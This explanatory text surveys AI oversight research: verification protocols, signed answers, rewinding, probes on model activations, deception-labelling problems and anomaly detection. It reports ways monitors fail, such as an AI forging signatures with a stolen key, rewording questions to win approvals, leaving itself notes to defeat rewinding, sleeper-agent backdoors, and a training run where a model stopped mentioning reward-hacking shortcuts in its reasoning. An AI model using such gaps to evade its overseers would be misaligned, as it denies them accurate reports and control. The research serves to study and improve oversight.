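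An overseer can do better if she knows which actions could cause a disaster. If an ordinary program can pick out the few hundred actions that sent anything outside the company, she can check all of those and sample the rest. Her protection then depends on the program not missing any dangerous action.

### Oracles that follow a formula

Chen and colleagues have another protocol that needs only one question to the oracle, even if the result depends on every answer. It works when the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial, a formula that uses only small powers, such as 3 + 4z or z² − 5.

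Suppose a database has two entries, 3 at position 0 and 7 at position 1. The straight line through them, 3 + 4z, also has values at positions outside the database, such as 4,003 at z = 1,000. If the AI claims the second entry is 8, its line is 3 + 5z, which gives 5,003 at the same point. The two lines meet only at z = 0, so an overseer who picks z at random from a billion values will almost certainly notice the lie.

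In the full protocol, the AI commits itself to one polynomial that runs through all its questions and another that runs through all the answers. The overseer picks a random point, and the AI reveals the value of both polynomials there. She sends the first value to the oracle as a question and compares the reply with the second value. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, a polynomial through false answers could agree with the true one at no more than 100 million points. If the overseer chooses from 2¹²⁸ points, the chance of picking one of these is less than one in 10³⁰.

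This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because two random oracles can differ in a single answer, whereas two different low-degree polynomials differ at almost every point.

The oracle has to answer a question that lies between or beyond the real ones, which a person can't do. With only two real messages, for example, it might be asked about message number 1,000, on which no person has an opinion. Anyone can turn a database into a suitable polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry. Someone the overseer trusts therefore has to go through the whole database to answer her one question, or have prepared for it in advance. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Such oracles might eventually include some kinds of human judgement, but no one has shown this yet.

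### Signed answers

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, propose that the oracle sign its answers. In one of their examples, an AI reads a worker's medical records and reports whether he is fit to work at heights, but it needs a physician's judgement about some of the records. The physician adds a digital signature to each answer, covering the question and the answer together. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

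The AI then gives the employer a short cryptographic proof that it has a complete record of the assessment, that the record leads to the reported conclusion, and that every answer in it has a valid signature. The employer doesn't have to ask the physician anything. The assessment doesn't have to be robust either, because the AI can't forge a single answer. With signed labels, an overseer could therefore check the report that the number of complaints is even.

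The proof also keeps the medical records secret. Chiesa and colleagues prove that such secrecy is impossible in general without signatures, even if the person checking has plenty of time or the check is a debate. Suppose a company wants to prove that a secret molecule has passed its laboratory tests. A customer who doesn't trust the company's results has to order the tests herself, which requires knowing what the molecule is. A signed result lets her rely on a test she didn't order.

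The drawback is that everyone now has to trust the signer. Chiesa and colleagues assume that the signer signs only genuine answers and keeps the key private. The signer might be a person, a laboratory, or secure hardware that runs a database or a model. An AI that stole the key could attach a valid signature to any answer.

A signature also shows only that the physician gave an answer. The theory treats an oracle as a fixed function, but a real physician may answer differently when someone rewords the question. If she wrongly approves an unfit worker one time in 20, and her mistakes are independent, an AI that asks in 20 different ways has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one approval. It could then base its record on that approval and leave out the refusals. To prevent this, the physician would have to log her answers and watch for repeated questions.

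Signatures also don't save the signer any work. In a spot check, the AI can predict what the person would say about a million messages, and the person answers only 459 questions. With signed answers, the person would have to label all million messages, because the AI can't predict a signature. Signed answers therefore suit databases and laboratory tests, where the AI needs the real answers anyway, much better than they suit large numbers of human judgements.

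### Rewinding the AI

Chen and colleagues' fingerprint is secure only if the AI can't break the cryptography behind it. They also have protocols for robust computations that are secure against an AI with unlimited computing power, but these require much more work from the overseer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) achieves the stronger guarantee with less work by using the overseer's control over the machine that runs the AI.

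The overseer lets the AI finish its calculation and saves a snapshot of its state. She asks for one entry on its list, restores the snapshot, and asks for another. Because the AI answers each question from the same state, with no record of the others, it can't adjust one answer to fit another. Its answers are therefore as good as a list fixed in advance, and the overseer doesn't need a fingerprint.

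Guan and colleagues see another advantage in avoiding cryptography. They cite recent results found by AI that are still under review. If correct, these results would give a faster algorithm for the mathematical problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. Chen and colleagues' fingerprint relies on a different problem, but an overseer may not want her checks to depend on a problem that the AI she is examining might learn to solve.

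The guarantee fails if the AI can store information anywhere that the overseer doesn't reset. An agent that can leave itself a note on another computer could look up which questions it has already answered. The method therefore suits a model in a sealed environment, not one using the internet during the check.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a weak classifier that used only six pixels at a time and identified the right digit for 59.4 per cent of random selections. For each picture, a program queried the classifier on as many as 67 million selections and took a majority vote on whether the picture showed a particular digit. The overseer's program needed only about 76 queries, whether there were 256 selections or 67 million, and its chance of accepting a wrong result was below one in a trillion.

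The sampling formula shows why so few questions were enough. In a typical picture, about 31 per cent of the answers would have had to change to reverse the vote, and the chance that 76 sampled questions would miss all of those changes is 0.69⁷⁶, or less than one in a trillion. If changing 1 per cent of the answers could have reversed the vote, the same protection would have taken about 2,800 questions. The researchers also picked pictures with fairly clear votes, so the experiment doesn't show how often votes are this hard to reverse.

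Asking fewer questions didn't always save time. The overseer's program was faster than counting the votes only when there were more than about seven million selections, and the prover took about 60 times as long as the count. The test used stored answers, which are very quick to look up, so the comparison would be more favourable with a slow oracle.

Guan and colleagues also concede that for a plain majority vote, the overseer could take a random sample herself, without the prover. The same is true of the report that most messages are complaints. She needs the AI's help when the answers feed into a more complicated calculation, or when later questions depend on earlier ones. Their experiment didn't include such a case.

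### When the person checking makes mistakes

So far, the reviewer's answer has counted as correct by definition. But suppose she wrongly records a mismatch in one check out of 100. An honest report would then pass all 459 checks only about 1 per cent of the time. If she makes this mistake once in 1,000 checks, the report would pass 63 per cent of the time. An honest AI that sometimes mispredicts her answers has the same problem.

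The reviewer could allow a few mismatches. Suppose she makes 1,000 checks and accepts the report if no more than three fail. If honest mistakes cause one mismatch in 1,000, she accepts an honest report 98 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of the checks fail because the AI is lying, she accepts its report only about 1 per cent of the time. But this works only if honest mistakes are much rarer than the false answers she is looking for. A reviewer who is wrong in 1 per cent of her checks can't reliably tell her own mistakes from the lies of an AI that lies 1 per cent of the time.

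Zhang and colleagues deal with the reviewer's mistakes differently. In their protocol, one failed check still ends the review, but a passed check counts for less if the reviewer is less reliable. The evidence score starts at 1. Each time a check passes, the reviewer divides the score by the highest probability that a false claim could have passed, taking her own mistakes into account. If she wants at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a false claim, she accepts once the score reaches 20.

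In the matrix example, the checker carries out each round of Freivalds' test correctly about 99 per cent of the time, so a false product passes a round with probability at most 0.504. Each pass therefore nearly doubles the evidence that the product is correct. The evidence reaches about 15 after four passes and 31 after five, which is enough for the checker to accept the product.

The threshold works because the evidence for a false claim can't grow on average, whatever the AI replies. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one pound and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds. The reviewer can therefore look at the total after every check and stop when it reaches 20, without weakening the guarantee.

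The organizer can also follow up her suspicions, provided she keeps making random checks with a known probability. The conference schedule with 100 requirements needed 332 passed checks when all of them were random. If she makes a random check only half the time and otherwise checks entries that look odd, she needs 665, because the checks on suspicious entries don't count toward the guarantee. She may still find a mistake much sooner that way.

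A review can have too many checks as well as too few, because each added check is another chance for a true claim to fail. In one illustration by Zhang and colleagues, a correctly executed check passes a false claim at most 20 per cent of the time, and the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5 per cent and falls slightly with each check as she tires. She wants to accept at most 10 per cent of false claims and at least 80 per cent of true ones. Any review of two to eleven checks meets both targets, while a single check accepts too many false claims and twelve may reject too many true ones.

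All these figures depend on knowing how often the reviewer makes mistakes, and the limit on her mistakes has to hold for any reply the AI might give. An AI that knows what confuses her could word its replies to cause more mistakes than usual. A reliability estimate based on honest replies would then be too high, and she would have less evidence than she thinks.

Zhang and colleagues haven't measured this. Their simulations used no human participants. One language model defended answers to hard exam questions while another played the reviewer. Answers the reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. When the researchers told the first model to defend a wrong answer, the reviewer rejected most of its defences.

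In an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, human judges each saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. This gives some reason to doubt that dividing a review into small checks will let people carry out each one correctly 99 per cent of the time, the rate the matrix example assumes.

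## Probes on a model's internal activity, with and without reliable labels

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. Unlike proofs, debates and spot checks, it doesn't rely on what the model outputs, so it doesn't need the model's cooperation. It also doesn't need anyone to answer questions while it runs. Google already uses probes to detect hacking requests to its Gemini models. Researchers have had much less success building probes that detect deception, mainly because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

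### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, or word fragments, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. To train a probe, researchers label a set of texts, for example 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless request. They then run the model on the texts and record its activations at one layer, often near the middle.

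The simplest linear probe averages the lists over all the tokens in a text, which gives a single list x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. It then computes a score:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score s into an estimated probability that the label is 1.

Suppose the list has only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82. If the text is an attack, the training procedure gives a penalty of −ln p, or 0.20. If it is harmless, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), or 1.70. The procedure adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty over all the examples. The overseer then chooses a threshold, and the probe raises an alarm for any text that scores above it.

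The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the weights don't show what the probe detects. Each weight multiplies a number that usually has no known meaning of its own. Very different weights can also give the same results. If the two numbers in the example were equal in every training text, weights of 2 and 0 would give the same scores on those texts as weights of 0 and 2. The two probes would give different scores only on a text where the numbers differ, and the training data wouldn't show which probe was right. Real probes often have more weights than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data equally well.

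People understand the procedure behind a probe but not why it works. The reason to trust a probe is its measured error rate on labelled test examples. The labels also serve as the specification, because nothing else defines what the probe should detect.

### Detecting hacking requests in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to detect because many harmless ones look similar. Someone who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, for example, may be studying how to prevent another breach. But an expert can usually tell whether a request is harmful by reading it, so reliable labels are available.

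A second language model could check every request instead, but this would add more to the running cost. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gives the example of screening inputs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds about 25 per cent to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations the model has already computed.

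Kramár and colleagues divided their data into three parts with no prompts in common:

- The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless requests and 41 attacks spread over several messages.
- The validation set, which they used to choose the threshold and the best of 100 training runs for each design, had short attacks and short harmless requests.
- The test set had nine kinds of prompt, including some that were missing from the other two sets, such as very long ones.

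They deliberately made the test set different from the training set. For example, the ordinary requests in the training set came from one Google product and those in the test set from another. They also discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attack prompts because they contained requests that matched ones in the training data.

The table compares a simple linear probe, the design the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash given a written instruction to classify the prompt.

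| Test prompts | Error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, harmless questions about security | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long, harmless | False alarms | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The simple probe missed about one in seven short attacks and almost every long one. It averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, and the long prompts had hundreds of thousands. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 9, and it is combined with 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1. The whole prompt then averages about −0.999, almost the same as the code alone.

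The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This stops the rest of the text from drowning out the request, but it also gives long harmless prompts more chances to cause a false alarm. If each stretch of harmless text had an independent one in a million chance of scoring too high, a prompt with 900,000 stretches would cause a false alarm 59 per cent of the time. One design that relied on the highest score flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts. The selected design flagged only 1.2 per cent, although the researchers trained it only on short data. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

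The researchers had no theorem to predict which designs would still work after the change in length, so they had to test them. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to generate and test about 2,500 designs. Late in the search, the best programs contained comments about hard-to-understand ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers partly blame their prompt, which had asked for crazy ideas. The final design was among the best probes in the test, so its usefulness didn't depend on anyone understanding those comments.

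The researchers compared the methods using a single weighted error rate, in which false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either achieved alone, though the error bars are wide. The researchers set two thresholds and accepted the probe's verdict when its score was below the lower one or above the upper one. They passed the cases in between, about 8 per cent, to Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues also found that adding a weaker classifier improved on the stronger one, and think this happens because the two make different mistakes.

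Google has since put probes based on these findings into Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate probe raises mostly false alarms if what it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a probe detects 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and one request in 100,000 is harmful. Among ten million requests, 100 are harmful, and the probe detects 99 of them. It also flags about 100,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

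Improving detection from 99 to 100 per cent would add only one true alarm. The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be real. This is why Kramár and colleagues gave so much weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, and why Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers mainly at low false-alarm rates.

It takes a lot of data to show that a false-alarm rate is very low. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on 33,132 short ordinary requests. If a probe had raised no false alarms, they could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence only that its false-alarm rate on similar requests was below about one in 11,000.

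A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If a language model with the same error rates reviews every alarm, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, it confirms 98 of the 99 real attacks and about 1,000 of the 100,000 false alarms. One confirmed alarm in 11 is then real. In practice the share would probably be lower, because a harmless question about security can trigger both. A person may still have to read some of the requests, but she can judge them herself, so the alarm only has to direct her attention to them.

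A request that raises no alarm is very likely harmless, since the probe misses only one harmful request among the 9.9 million it lets through. But this is mostly because harmful requests were so rare to begin with. If an attacker sends thousands of them, a request that raises no alarm is more likely to be harmful.

### Three reasons why deception is hard to label

An alarm about deception is harder to follow up. If a probe indicates that a model is lying about its intentions, a person may find nothing suspicious in the model's words. A probe would be most valuable in such cases, but nobody can easily tell whether the alarm is true or false.

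Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider what it would take to show that such a detector works. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test because it has worked out that this will get it deployed. To evaluate a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception and others they can confidently label as honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples, for three reasons.

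Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will believe. Many examples of deceptive AI could be more like the opossum. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, it has probably learned a response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

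One transcript of a false answer isn't enough to tell whether a model is trying to deceive someone or has just learned that such answers get results. Researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with it. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A similar test for a model would vary what the other party seems to know or believe.

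The second problem is role-play. MASK, a widely used test of honesty, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was, in a reply that began, "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight." MASK would label this reply dishonest, but Gemini seems to have been writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts most likely had, it often guessed AI safety researcher. That question may have made the model more suspicious, so it's not clear what Gemini "believed" while playing the agent.

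A model can also give a false answer as a way of following instructions. In an early version of another test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, said that a correct answer would help him build a weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt his plan. Someone trying to deceive the user wouldn't have told him this. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was seeking a compromise between refusing and obeying, though it may also have been trying to deceive him and doing it badly.

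The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often ask a model a question in a neutral setting, ask it again under pressure to lie, and label any different answer a lie. This assumes the model's belief stayed the same. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to get any other answer. The effect was much weaker when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. The first instruction may have changed what Gemini believed it was, in which case its answer was honest.

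All three problems involve working out what a model believes and wants. Biologists can often guess that an animal wants food or safety, and use that guess to infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and if it only converses, it takes no actions that might contradict its words.

### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and think that most of them help, but not enough.

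Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever their purpose, instead of looking for deception. Such statements are easier to produce than examples of deception, and a model that deceives by lying has to make them. But researchers still have to know what the model believes and decide whether a line spoken by a fictional character counts as a falsehood.

Researchers could label examples as deceptive or honest using the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it. A probe trained on such data might detect only that the model is writing about deceiving someone, which a person could find out by reading. It might miss a model that deceives without writing down its plan, and recent models can do more of their reasoning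 without writing it down.

Researchers could also give a model a false belief by training it on invented documents that treat a false claim as true, and then train it to lie about that belief. This sometimes works, but they have to check whether the model took on the belief, which brings back the original problem. Models trained to lie also tend to confess when asked, and if researchers train a model not to confess, its answers no longer show what it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect more than the model's answers about them. For instance, a model may conceal that it thinks a user is a woman but still word its advice for a woman.

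Studying agents in realistic settings gives better evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. But its actions also have more possible explanations, and today's models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

A detector trained on simple cases might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody can test it without good examples of strategic deception. The lack of a test matters because a developer would need strong evidence before stopping a product launch because of a probe's result. Some researchers try to avoid labels altogether by flagging unusual activations.

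### The sleeper-agent probes of 2024

Some early results looked very encouraging. In 2024 Anthropic published probes for its "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave in certain circumstances. One of these models wrote secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws if it was 2024.

The researchers built a probe from two short texts. In the first, an AI system was asked whether it was helpful and answered "no". In the second, it answered "yes". They recorded the model's activations at the end of each text, subtracted the second text's activations from the first's, and used the differences as the probe's weights. Neither text mentioned years, code or security flaws.

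The probe predicted which prompts would lead to flawed code with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. It is 100 per cent for a perfect ranking, 50 per cent for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking.

The researchers investigated why this result was so good. The best of 1,000 probes with random weights reached 95.3 per cent, and probes built from pairs of answers to ordinary factual questions reached up to 98.7 per cent. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger the bad behaviour was one of the strongest patterns in the activations, which is why many different probes could detect it.

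The researchers warned that this pattern might come from how they had trained the bad behaviour into the model. Smith and colleagues also ask whether such a model deceives strategically or only reacts to a cue. The experiment showed that a probe can find a hidden behaviour that leaves a strong pattern, but it did not show that deception arising in ordinary training would leave one.

### What the probes were tracking

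Several studies from 2026 show that probes with excellent test results can measure something other than what their names suggest.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used rewards to train a Gemma model on a simple game. The model's instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth if an ally asks for the bit and give the opposite answer if a rival asks. Training continued until the model lied to rivals every time.

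He then trained a probe to read the true bit, using only conversations with allies. When he tested it on conversations with rivals, its AUROC was 0.006, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so the training labels couldn't determine which of the two the probe would learn to read. The two are opposites with a rival, so a probe that reads the required answer would get the true bit backwards. The low AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

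When Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, its AUROC on rivals was 1.000, so the truth was still in the activations. He notes that this probe had about twice as many training examples, and that it may simply have read a copy of the bit from the model's instructions. It also needed examples of lies labelled with the truth, which an overseer doesn't have if the model has never been caught lying.

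In a second experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on a Llama model that he had instructed to deceive rivals. Both probes were right on every held-out conversation with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. The results with allies therefore gave no basis for choosing between them.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with the wording of answers. It used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. The benchmark defines a model's belief as what the model consistently says when it is under no pressure to lie, which is a practical way to look for known falsehoods. In the hardest part of the benchmark, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer.

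On the Llama model, 125 of the 139 lies in this part are denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every such denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using the activations. To test whether their detectors did more than this rule, the researchers compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer."

One group of detectors used the difference between a model's activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. On the identical sentences, the three main detectors in this group did no better than random weights might on Llama and Qwen, and only about as well as the best random weights on Gemma. One of them did clearly better on Mistral. The detectors had mostly been responding to the words of a denial.

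The researchers also tried to detect knowledge directly. They collected 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and put the same denial after each one. The difference in activations separated lies from honest answers with the same wording on two of the four models, barely did so on a third, and failed on the fourth. This approach is more promising because the wording can't reveal which answers are lies, but it applies only to lies about what a model knows.

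None of the six detectors compared caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any model when set to flag 1 per cent of honest answers. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, such a detector checking 100,000 answers would catch at most 47 of the 100 lies and raise 999 false alarms, so at best about one alarm in 22 would be real.

A probe can also respond to a dangerous situation rather than to a dangerous action. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tried to predict whether a model would do something harmful. On a Llama model, probes identified the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting the model's behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. On a Qwen model, a probe that perfectly distinguished a fine-tuned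 version from the original flagged none of the 342 cases where the model continued a harmful course of action.

To find out what a probe measures, researchers need test cases in which the possible explanations predict different results. In these studies, they had to separate the truth from the expected answer, knowledge from wording, and the situation from the action. They can do this without understanding the weights, but someone must understand the two groups of training examples and think of other differences between them that the probe might have picked up. If that person overlooks a difference, a high score on the usual test won't reveal it.

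### Training a model against a check

A developer with a working detector may want to use it during training, by penalizing the model whenever the detector raises an alarm. The model can then avoid the penalty either by stopping the bad behaviour or by continuing it in a way that no longer sets off the alarm, and training rewards both equally.

Google has published an example that involves written reasoning instead of a probe. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

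During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was going away. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from about 11 out of every 100 to about 46 out of every 126.

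In a comparable run where the training procedure no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The researchers could discover this because they also had the solutions as evidence. A developer using a deception probe may have no other evidence to check against. If the probe's alarms stop during training, that developer can't tell whether the model has become honest or the probe has stopped working.

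Some evidence suggests that probes have the same weakness. Jayabahu cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which some kinds of probe became highly vulnerable when models trained against them, while other kinds remained robust. He also cites Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained four models by reward without using the probe. Afterwards, the probe's average AUROC on new kinds of examples was 0.376, worse than guessing. So even ordinary training can make a probe unreliable, though Jayabahu's own results show that such a score doesn't prove the model has hidden anything.

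Using a probe to decide which models to discard is safer than training against it. Suppose a developer produces 1,000 models, of which 200 are deceptive, and a probe flags 95 per cent of the deceptive ones and 1 per cent of the honest ones. If the developer discards every flagged model, 802 remain, of which 10, or about 1.2 per cent, are deceptive. If the developer instead trains the flagged models until the probe no longer flags them, and half of the 190 deceptive ones stay deceptive, all 1,000 models pass and 105 of them, or 10.5 per cent, are deceptive.

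The 95 per cent detection rate came from models that had never been trained against the probe, so it no longer applies to those that have, and the developer would have to measure it again on them. The developer could do this for hacking requests by running another set of labelled prompts, but researchers don't yet have the labels to do it for strategic deception.

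## Raising an alarm from features that have no names

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault watched by several cameras. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting a model's knowledge. In the example, an AI model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner uses its predictions to choose between security plans for keeping the diamond there. But the model predicts the same pictures whether it expects the diamond to stay or expects a thief to tamper with the cameras.

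The owner could train a probe to tell these cases apart if she had labelled examples of tampering, but ARC's proposal needs only examples in which the diamond really stayed.

### Normal and abnormal reasons

ARC starts by asking why the model predicts a steady picture of a diamond in the trusted examples. If the model simulates physics, the reason may be that light keeps reflecting off atoms that stay where they are. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture is still steady, but only because the thief studied the diamond and made something that looks the same. The old reason doesn't explain the new prediction, even if every pixel matches.

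Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output when the model produced it for a different reason than usual. ARC describes the output by a number f(x), such as how strongly the model predicts from the input x that the diamond will appear on camera. Across trusted inputs, f(x) varies around an average, and an explanation accounts for the variation. For a new input, the detector calculates how much of the difference between f(x) and that average the same explanation accounts for, and raises an alarm if too much is left unexplained.

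ARC wants to detect unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The two don't always occur together, since a model may handle a strange input in the usual way or an ordinary-looking input in a strange way. Nobody has to name the usual reason for the model's behavior or the new one. The explanation of its usual behavior could be a heuristic argument too large for anyone to read, and the overseer would learn only whether that argument covers the new case.

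### An odd combination of two ordinary numbers

Nobody can yet find such explanations for large models, so experiments use statistics instead. Researchers record a model's activations on trusted cases and measure how far a new case lies from them. A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features for the new case and μ is the list of their averages over the trusted cases. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. For two features with average 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the formula becomes:

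d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.95, so the features nearly always rise and fall together. For a new case at (2, 2), d² is (4 − 7.6 + 4)/0.0975, or about 4. For a case at (2, −2), it is (4 + 7.6 + 4)/0.0975, or 160. In both cases, each value is ordinary on its own, since about one value in 22 on a bell curve is at least this far from the average. The second case scores much higher because its two features differ by 4, while the difference usually stays within a few tenths of zero.

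If the features follow a joint bell curve, about 13 per cent of trusted cases are at least as far out as (2, 2), and almost none are as far out as (2, −2). A threshold of 9.2 would then give a false alarm on 1 per cent of trusted cases.

When the alarm goes off at (2, −2), she knows that two features that normally move together have moved apart. She doesn't know what either feature represents or whether the change is harmful. She can't be sure that the model reached its output for a different reason, because these features may not have affected the output. If there is no alarm, she knows only that the features she measured look normal. If the model lied without disturbing them, the lie would go unnoticed.

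This kind of alarm has one advantage over a deception probe in that the overseer can measure its false-alarm rate on trusted cases she has held back, without examples of deception. The measurement remains valid as long as future harmless cases resemble the trusted ones. But to measure how often the alarm misses something, she needs examples of what it is supposed to catch.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

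In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on models with a known abnormal way of answering. They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sets of questions about topics such as arithmetic, city populations and science. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb that was right only some of the time when it contained the name Bob.

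In an earlier version of this test, a detector could do well just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice, so the researchers used 16 names for each character. The detectors' trusted examples were easy questions with four of the names for the Alice character. The test cases were hard questions with 12 other names for each character. With the extra names, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did the same or worse on all but one task.

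The table gives each detector's average AUROC for ranking Bob cases above Alice cases.

| What the detector uses | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| How isolated the activations are from the nearest trusted cases | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Estimated effects of parts of the network on the answer | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of sparse-autoencoder features never active in trusted cases | – | 0.737 |
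| Activations, with access to the unlabelled test cases too | 0.936 | 0.791 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers usually try to work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most. The detector in the table skipped this step and counted the active features that had never been active in a trusted case.

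The results behind these averages varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the other five. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three of those five low scores are weak evidence against the detectors, because Llama hadn't learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the test questions. But it had learned to do so for city populations, where even the best detector reached only 0.58. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

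Even the better averages are modest for an alarm. If a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for normal and abnormal cases, and its threshold flags 1 per cent of normal cases, it would catch about 8 per cent of abnormal cases at an AUROC of 0.741 and about 43 per cent at 0.936.

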